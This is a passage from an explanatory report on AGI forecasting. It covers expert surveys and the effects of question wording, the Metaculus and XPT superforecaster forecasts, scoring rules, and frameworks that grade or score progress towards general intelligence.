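The forecasts for single occupations support this. In 2023 the group's dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than its date for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task, including all of a surgeon's work. So thinking about a particular job seems to lead people to give later dates, even when the question doesn't mention the whole economy.

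The later date isn't necessarily the better one. Someone who has just thought about surgery may give a more considered answer, or may fix on the hardest case and overestimate how much longer it will take. As a rough check, Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If each area kept the same pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. However, many of these areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and progress in them is weak evidence of when machines will be able to do every task.

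### Fixed years against fixed probabilities

Forecasts also differed greatly between fixed-probability and fixed-year questions. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. For people who gave a probability for each year, the 50% date was 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups, so it depends partly on the organisers' decision to split respondents evenly between them.

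The same thing happened with much more ordinary events. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents by what year machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, and only about 15% gave a year after 2043. But when they asked other respondents how likely this was by 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

The pattern has appeared in every edition since 2016, and no one has established its cause. One guess is that asking about a particular year makes people think of reasons for doubt, while asking for a date makes them imagine the event happening. The size of the difference suggests that many respondents form their beliefs while answering.

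### Nearer milestones

The 39 narrower tasks ranged from folding laundry to proving new theorems. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. In 2023 respondents thought 33 of the tasks were at least 50% likely to be feasible within ten years. They expected some by 2028, such as building a website that takes payments and fine-tuning a language model (training it further for a particular purpose) without human help. The six tasks with later dates included wiring a new house, writing a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do publishable mathematics.

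Thirty-two tasks appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Nearer dates have less room to move, but the change for HLMI was also larger in proportion. HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, a fall of more than a third. A task that was ten years away in 2022 and whose date moved one year earlier would have been eight years away in 2023, a fall of a fifth.

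Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016. Fifteen of the tasks had later dates in the newer editions, although HLMI had an earlier one. Some delays were unavoidable, since a task that researchers expected by 2020 and still did not think feasible in 2023 could only move later. But if researchers estimated HLMI dates by adding up the steps needed to reach it, you would expect the task and HLMI dates to move together more than they did.

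### How much the calculation matters

Adamczewski tested whether different calculations would have changed the published results. He first checked the fitted curves and found that about 15% of them matched people's answers very poorly. One respondent thought the event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1. This happens because the sum of squared errors counts a gap of ten percentage points the same everywhere on the scale, although near 100% it represents a huge difference in belief. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three answers. The group's curve barely changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

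Taking the median of the curves at each year instead of the mean had a bigger effect, mostly on the early and late dates. The mean rises sooner because a few people who are confident of early arrival pull it up, and it takes longer to approach 100% because a few sceptics hold it down. The effect was greatest for FAOL, where respondents were sharply divided. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The published median of 2116 falls between these groups and represents the views of few respondents in either.

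Adamczewski's most important change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combine the answers with equal weight. The table compares his preferred result with his reruns of the original method, which gave a slightly earlier FAOL date than the published one.

| Calculation | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
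| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined date of 2073 is 26 years later than the familiar 2047, mainly because it includes the FAOL answers. The last column shows the effect of the median. Even with the later FAOL answers, the combined curve reaches 80% sooner than the original HLMI curve. Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, and only moderate confidence that the two questions should be combined.

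He combined the two dates for a practical reason. He looked at 20 papers that cited the survey, and seven of them reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. People who know the survey from these papers would think that researchers expect machines to overtake people at everything around the middle of the century, and wouldn't learn that the same researchers gave a date in the next century when asked about jobs. But no group of respondents gave 2073, the combined date, and a reader who sees only that figure won't learn how much the wording mattered. It seems better to report both dates and say that they conflict.

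### Two smaller surveys, 2018 and 2019

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 406 randomly chosen people at three AI conferences to take a survey, and 164 completed it. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of those tasks. The median forecasts for when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching a given share were 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%.

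Respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This fits Ord's worry that a forecast of near-complete automation depends mostly on the last few tasks. HLMI and FAOL both require 100%, which helps to explain why their dates are late, but not why they differ.

The survey also asked whether one broadly capable system could do the work, rather than a collection of specialised ones. Respondents expected a single system to be able to do 90% of tasks after 32.5 years, somewhat later than a collection. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years for both. In the 99% scenarios, fifteen people gave dates so distant that Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted them as "never".

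The survey included four questions about events in the next few years, such as whether OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. Of 157 experts, 41 gave at least one of these events a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Nobody without inside information should be that certain, so about a quarter of the experts probably had little practice at estimating probabilities.

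*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, conducted mostly in late 2019. Of the 2,652 people contacted, 524 responded, and the forecasts use 296 of those responses. The survey asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, an easier milestone than the one in Grace's 2016 survey, which covered every task. Respondents still gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, about the same date as in the 2016 survey. It seems likelier that many of them paid little attention to the exact definition than that researchers had become more pessimistic since 2016.

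Their fixed-probability questions again produced earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues put the reduction at 57%, but they misread a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage, and the reduction is actually about 43%. They also found no correlation between a respondent's date for human-level AI and their dates for nearer milestones. This is more direct evidence that researchers don't base their long-range forecasts on their short-range ones.

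The most unusual part of the study was a repeat sample. Each edition of Grace's survey questions a new set of people, so a change in the result could come from researchers changing their minds or from a change in who answers. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 people from 2016 again, using the original definition of HLMI. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. This group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years, or from 46 years away to 57.

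With only 49 people, a change of this size could easily be chance, and it was not statistically significant overall. People asked fixed-year questions gave noticeably later answers than before, while those asked fixed-probability questions hardly changed theirs. The safest reading is that individual researchers showed no sign of moving their dates earlier between 2016 and 2019, although language models improved a great deal in that time.

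No one has published a similar repeat sample for 2022 and 2023, when the main survey's date shifted by 13 years. Those editions were little more than a year apart, a short time for a field's membership to turn over, so many researchers probably changed their minds. But the data can't show how many did, or whether they had thought much about the question before.

### The unpublished 2024 edition

The main survey has a newer edition, from 2024, but its results do not appear to be public. AI Impacts said in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", and in April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey of experts. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced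 AI. This finding concerns policy and does not include a date for HLMI.

The most recent published answers date from October 2023, so they are more than three years old and predate today's systems. Since then, the task time horizon of the best models has grown from minutes to about a working week. The 2023 figures don't measure what researchers think now, and a new survey might well give earlier dates, as the 2023 edition did after the release of ChatGPT.

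## Forecasting platforms and tournaments, from 2020

Since 2020, forecasting websites and tournaments have also produced dates for AGI. The AI researchers who answer surveys know the technology, but nobody checks whether they forecast well, and they lose nothing by being wrong. The websites and tournaments score forecasts where they can, and some recruit superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in past tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions.

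### Why ask people with a record of accuracy?

Much of the evidence for superforecasters comes from a tournament held by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Teams forecast events such as changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that such a figure depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow. The comparison with other forecasters is more useful. The project's methods did 60% better than the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, and 40% better than other teams.

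The argument for asking superforecasters about AGI is that estimating probabilities is a separate skill from knowing a subject. About a quarter of the experts in the 2018 conference survey gave some near-term event a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, a mistake that forecasters soon learn to avoid when their predictions are scored. Superforecasters may also be less prone to groupthink than people who all work in one field. But their skill may not apply to AGI, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* found only limited evidence that it extends even to technical subjects.

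### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster privately thinks there is a 70% chance that a company will release a new model by June. The table shows the score she can expect from each of three possible answers.

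| She reports | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The last column weights the two scores by her own belief. For 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 plus 0.3 × 0.81. She does best by reporting what she believes, and this holds for any belief. If she believes q and reports p, her expected score is

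q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part doesn't depend on her report, and the second part is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

A proper scoring rule can still fail to encourage honest forecasts if the organisers attach the wrong prize to it. When only the top few finishers win anything, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating, because she needs an exceptional score to win. Scoring also requires someone to decide whether the event has happened.

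### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events, and it scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In January, Anthony (2020) posted on Metaculus the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In August, Barnett (2020) posted a question about a more demanding system, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each question has four conditions. A shortened version of the conditions for the weaker system also appears in *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*

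| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge | Score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema Challenge | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam-style questions |
| Problem-solving | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, from images of the pages | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, at the first attempt |
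| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using a robot body |

The Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots, and the SAT is an American university entrance exam. A Winograd schema is a sentence that a reader needs everyday knowledge to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask questions meant to expose a machine.

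A single system has to meet all four conditions. It must be able to do things such as explain its exam answers or describe what it sees in the game, so four separate programs bundled together don't qualify.

Each forecaster gives a probability curve over future years. Metaculus numbers everyone's latest curves from oldest to newest and averages them, giving curve number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The published date is the median of this average. About 1,800 people have answered the general question, and with that many curves, the newest 100 carry about 70% of the weight. The community forecast can therefore respond quickly to news, but it depends mostly on a small share of the forecasters. 80,000 Hours suspects that these people are also unusually interested in AI.

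In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was around 2070. It fell fastest as new language models appeared in 2022 and early 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a drop from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. By February 2025, the median was April 2030. By the end of October 2025, it had moved later, to 2033, and the forecasters gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by October 2028 and the same chance after June 2045. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours also gave the median as 2033. A copy of the Metaculus page that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026 shows September 2032. That was about six months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the forecast may have moved since.

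### How checkable conditions narrow the target

Written conditions should prevent arguments about whether AGI has arrived, but they replace AGI with a short list of tasks. 80,000 Hours considers the general question too strict because robotics lags behind other AI, so a system that could do any remote job might still fail to build the model car. It also considers the question too loose because none of the conditions involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

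On Manifold, a site for betting with play money, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet Metaculus's conditions would fall short of what the market's author would call AGI. Only seven people had traded on it.

Small details can matter even more than the choice of feats, though they have little to do with how capable the system is. For the weaker question, the system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Data taken from much of the internet probably contains more, and companies rarely publish enough for anyone to check. In the Turing test, a judge could ask a commercial chatbot for something its makers forbid, and the refusal might reveal that it is a machine.

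This may explain why the forecast date for weakly general AI has hardly changed. The median was 2028 in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Three years later it was October 2027, and in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in April 2026 it was April 2028. AI improved a lot over those years, so the forecasters were probably thinking more about whether anyone would arrange and document a test that met every condition than about general progress.

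### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2021, Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger applied for a grant to study threats to humanity's survival, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which they run with Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts from June to October 2022. Karger described the design in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

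About 500 people applied after the organisers contacted universities, companies, think tanks and their own professional networks. Research assistants then judged who counted as an expert, and in which field. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. A superforecaster who took part wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that they had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but had contact with only a small fraction of the participants.

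The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team read other teams' forecasts and reasons and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasons at every stage, writing more than five million words in all.

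The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. They set money aside for bonuses on short-range questions in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. For persuasion, team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

Such votes reward arguments that people like, which may not make their forecasts any better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed a stricter measure, which compares each reader's Brier score before and after seeing an argument:

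(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

Here p is the reader's original probability, Δ is the change after reading, and y is the outcome. If an argument moves a reader from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the argument scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, it scores −0.20. The writer's score is the average over all readers, so a persuasive but misleading argument lowers it. But this measure also needs an outcome, so a forecast about 2100 can't be scored until then.

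### Scoring forecasts that resolve decades away

The promise of ten dollars in 2100 would motivate few people to think harder today, and many participants won't be alive to collect it. They also can't learn from their mistakes if they never find out about them. Karger and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters who expected to wait a long time for results made bolder forecasts and relied more on their favourite theories.

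They proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The organisers can score these predictions the same day, even if the event is 50 years away. If a forecaster expects the other team to look carefully for the truth, her best prediction of its median should be her own best estimate of the truth.

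That condition matters because teams that can talk to each other could agree on a number. If everyone expects everyone else to be lazy, they may all say 50% and score well. Two honest teams could also share a misconception and get top scores for it. A forecaster who knows something the others don't will usually score worse by using it. The participant quoted above worried about this, and thought the rule might encourage groupthink and discourage people from using evidence that is hard to put into words.

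Karger and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group received no reward for accuracy, one was rewarded for predicting what happened, and one was rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unrewarded one. But the questions resolved soon afterwards, and nobody has been able to test whether the method also improves forecasts of events decades away.

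On long-range questions about existential risk, the tournament's organisers asked participants for their own probability and then for a prediction of what superforecasters and experts would say. They rewarded only the second answer, although Hadshar describes the tournament's long-range forecasts as incentivised. The published results mostly use the first answer.

Another difficulty in forecasting AGI is deciding what counts as AGI. One of the tournament's questions was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. If he said nothing clear, a panel of experts would guess what he would say. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 at the end of 2100, so the forecast for that date is mostly a forecast of the panel's judgment.

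Leaving the decision to a later judge avoids Metaculus's problem with lists of feats, and the institute also uses this approach in the standing panel it started in 2025. But it doesn't shorten the wait, and participants must also forecast the judge's standards. Those standards could matter a great deal, since researchers looking at the same systems in September 2026 disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. Experts might also have dropped the term by 2100, as the participant noted, and a catastrophe could leave no experts to ask.

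### What the two groups forecast

The tournament also included a question closer to Metaculus's, about when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four conditions. These resembled the conditions for general AI, except that learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge* replaced building the model car. The table gives each group's median answers to both questions.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Date of "advanced AI" (90% range) |
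|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035 to 2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029 to 2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029 to 2100) |

These figures come from a small part of the tournament. At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the Bostrom question, and Hadshar lists only five AI experts among them. The 9% for 2030 could easily have been quite different with five other AI experts.

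Superforecasters gave later dates than experts on both questions, and much later than Metaculus. On 31 October 2022, the day the tournament closed, Metaculus's median for general AI was 2040. The tournament's definition had no robotics condition, so it should have been easier to meet, yet the superforecasters' median was 20 years later. 80,000 Hours treats the two definitions as the same, which understates the disagreement.

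Even forecasters with excellent records have given very different answers. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 63% chance by 2050. They used yet another definition of AGI, a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. But differences in definition seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1% and 31%. Samotsvety may have known more about AI, or its members may have been drawn to the subject because they already expected AGI soon.

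The tournament teams were similarly split in their written reasons. Forecasters who gave early dates pointed to the language and image models of the previous two years, and to the scaling hypothesis, the idea that larger models and more data will be enough to reach AGI without new theory. Those who gave late dates cited about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions, and expected a shortage of training data, a need for new breakthroughs, or final steps much harder than the earlier ones. Some also allowed for wars, recessions or deliberate slowdowns.

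The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so these results don't settle who was right about AGI.

### The survey after the tournament

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the organisers sent participants a follow-up survey, with no reward for accuracy and no discussion. This time AGI meant AI cheap and capable enough to fully replace human labour, or to transform the world just as profoundly. The median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts, and 20% among the 23 of those experts who specialised in AI.

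These forecasts are far more cautious than those about whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Linear interpolation between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 42% chance that he does so by 2070, three times their figure in the survey. Many more people answered the survey, which may explain some of the difference. But published researchers also gave much later dates when the question was about replacing workers, so the wording probably explains much of it.

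Some answers contradicted each other. The organisers asked about "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and superforecasters gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070. When asked separately about the same growth by 2100, without the label, they gave 3%, although an event can't be less likely by the later date. The AI experts' answers were further apart, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

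The form of the question also affected the answers. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Evidently, even forecasters with good records are subject to the wording effects that appear in surveys of researchers.

### How little the argument changed

The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement. On both AGI questions, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by about 40%. The spread of the AI experts' answers grew by 35% on advanced AI and tripled on the Bostrom question, although with only five experts, one person changing their answer could have caused this.

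Karger reports how the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 changed during the tournament. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger puts little weight on even this convergence, because other news at the time may have influenced the participants. Also, more experts than superforecasters dropped out, which makes the changes harder to interpret.

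The format may have caused some of the failure. Participants had 59 questions to discuss on a complicated website, and the superforecaster who wrote about the experience thought most of the useful discussion was over within a couple of weeks. Karger, who followed the conversations, saw some people change their minds after learning a fact they had missed. In other exchanges, an expert would cite Toby Ord's published estimates of existential risk, a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion, and they would make no more progress.

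Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. They support this with their finding that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

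The institute later tried a more intensive format with 22 people, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. A group worried about AI put its risk to humanity by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Their forecasts for the technology itself were similar. The worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The researchers then looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement about risk. By the participants' own estimates, even the best one they found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

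## Attempts to make general intelligence measurable, 2023 to 2025

Many early tests for AGI set a single task. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) collects several early proposals. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes and get a degree. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people are paid to do. A test like Goertzel's gives only a pass or a fail, so a robot that can't read and a robot that can't find the lecture hall would both fail, although the second is probably much closer to AGI. From 2023, several groups tried to measure a system's progress towards AGI by grading it in stages or by scoring many abilities separately.

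### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. Under these principles, a definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it. It should measure both breadth and quality of performance. It should include cognitive tasks, such as learning new skills, but not require physical ones. It should be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and the definition should mark stages on the way to AGI.

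The framework grades performance in five levels and divides systems into narrow ones, built for a clearly defined task, and general ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
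| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with "skilled adults", meaning people who already have the skill in question, so a system's English essays are compared only with those of fluent, literate people. They rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays at the Competent level, but it was weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated it Emerging overall.

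Rival definitions of AGI fall at different levels on this scale. Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI corresponds to level 1, while the definition in OpenAI's charter fits level 4 better. Forecasters who use these two definitions are therefore predicting events three levels apart.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where an AI agent works without supervision. At the levels between, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert that leads the work. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow, so a company could use an Expert AGI only to summarise documents. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI, so a system that people always kept under close control might never qualify.

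The framework's main gap is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100%. Until someone settles this, a system's level is a matter of opinion. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update to the framework paper rated AI as Emerging, not yet Competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They proposed five grades, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are.

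### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who also worked on the levels, uses a simpler scale in interviews. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, he calls a system "minimal AGI" when it can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.

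Minimal AGI is probably an easier target than Competent AGI. A typical English speaker can't translate a contract into Japanese, so minimal AGI wouldn't need to either. If translation were among the tasks that counted, Competent AGI would have to do it as well as the median person who can translate.

Legg's proposed test requires a system to pass a suite of typical human cognitive tasks, after which teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weakness after months of searching. This makes it harder for a company to prepare its system for a known list of questions. But the result depends on how hard the teams search, and someone still has to decide which failures are serious enough to count.

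In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the psychologist Gary Marcus accuses Legg of lowering the standard for AGI. Legg had defined it in an earlier post as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus says this "dramatically moves the goal posts" from the definition the two had discussed in public the year before. However, Legg may have been returning to an old definition, since his wording is close to the one that Morris and colleagues trace to him and Goertzel in the early 2000s.

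### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in turning a definition into a number. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and his 32 co-authors include Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

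Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many tests to many people and using factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which scores rise and fall together. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities such as motor skills and touch, and gave ten cognitive domains 10 points each.

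| Domain | Examples of what a system must do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get top marks in advanced American school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word; proofread a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
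| Working memory | Rearrange a short list; answer questions about a whole film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture; fold a cube mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech; tell which note is higher | 0 | 6 |
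| Speed | Do sums quickly; react to a flash; move a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points within each domain come from smaller tests, most of which have a pass mark. The pattern puzzles, known as Raven's matrices, are given both as pictures and as verbal descriptions. On each version, a system gets one point if it reaches the 50th percentile of people and two if it reaches the 90th. For memory storage, testers start a new session and turn off internet search so that the system can't reread the earlier conversation.

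No one seems to have published scores for 2026 models, and the paper's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would very likely score higher. On Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, a different index of AI capability, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Scores on that index can't be converted into points on the ten-domain test, but the 57% dates from mid-2025 and is probably a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

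### How a system without lasting memory could score 90%

The total is a plain sum of the domain scores, so a system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and say that such a system would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

"A Definition of AGI" (2025) compares a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest part. The comparison fits badly with the paper's total score, which adds up scores from ten domains and so lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. To address this, the paper recommends publishing all ten scores alongside the total. The problem disappears at 100%, the only score that counts as AGI, because a system needs full marks in every domain to reach it.

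Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a different calculation, based on the generalised mean. With each domain score x written as a fraction between 0 and 1, this is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. The system with no lasting memory scores 90% when p is 1 and 81% when p is 0.5. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any domain is zero. Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by measuring the area under the curve of scores across a range of values.

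A severe penalty can hide progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so the geometric mean gives both of them 0%. With p set to 0.5, they get 15% and 49%. An ordinary average seems better for tracking progress, and a harsher one for judging whether a system could do a job that needs every ability.

A generality score depends as much on its weights as on its formula. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives sensorimotor ability half of its generality score. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would score 50% on that measure and 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

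### Are human tests valid for machines?

Two years before the ten-domain test, Morris and colleagues warned that many psychological tests might not be valid for machines. Pattern puzzles, for example, are useful for testing people because someone who does well on them usually does well on many other mental tasks. But a model might do well on them only because its training included thousands of similar puzzles.

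Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a good reasoning score may not predict an AI system's other abilities, so they give reasoning the same weight as everything else and treat the puzzles as a test of abstract reasoning alone. To reduce the risk that a model has already seen the questions, they use two private sets of puzzles and advise testers to rephrase published questions.

This reply addresses the weight of one domain, but not whether the ten domains are the right ones for machines. Psychologists group abilities together because they vary together in people, and they may vary differently in machines. The blog post *Continual Learning* points out that the theory describes how test scores are related without explaining why, but still calls it the most useful summary available. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies in which many capabilities rose with the computing power used in training,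 which is some evidence that machine abilities also vary together. But a model that scores 10 in mathematics and 0 in memory storage has a profile that would be very strange in a person.

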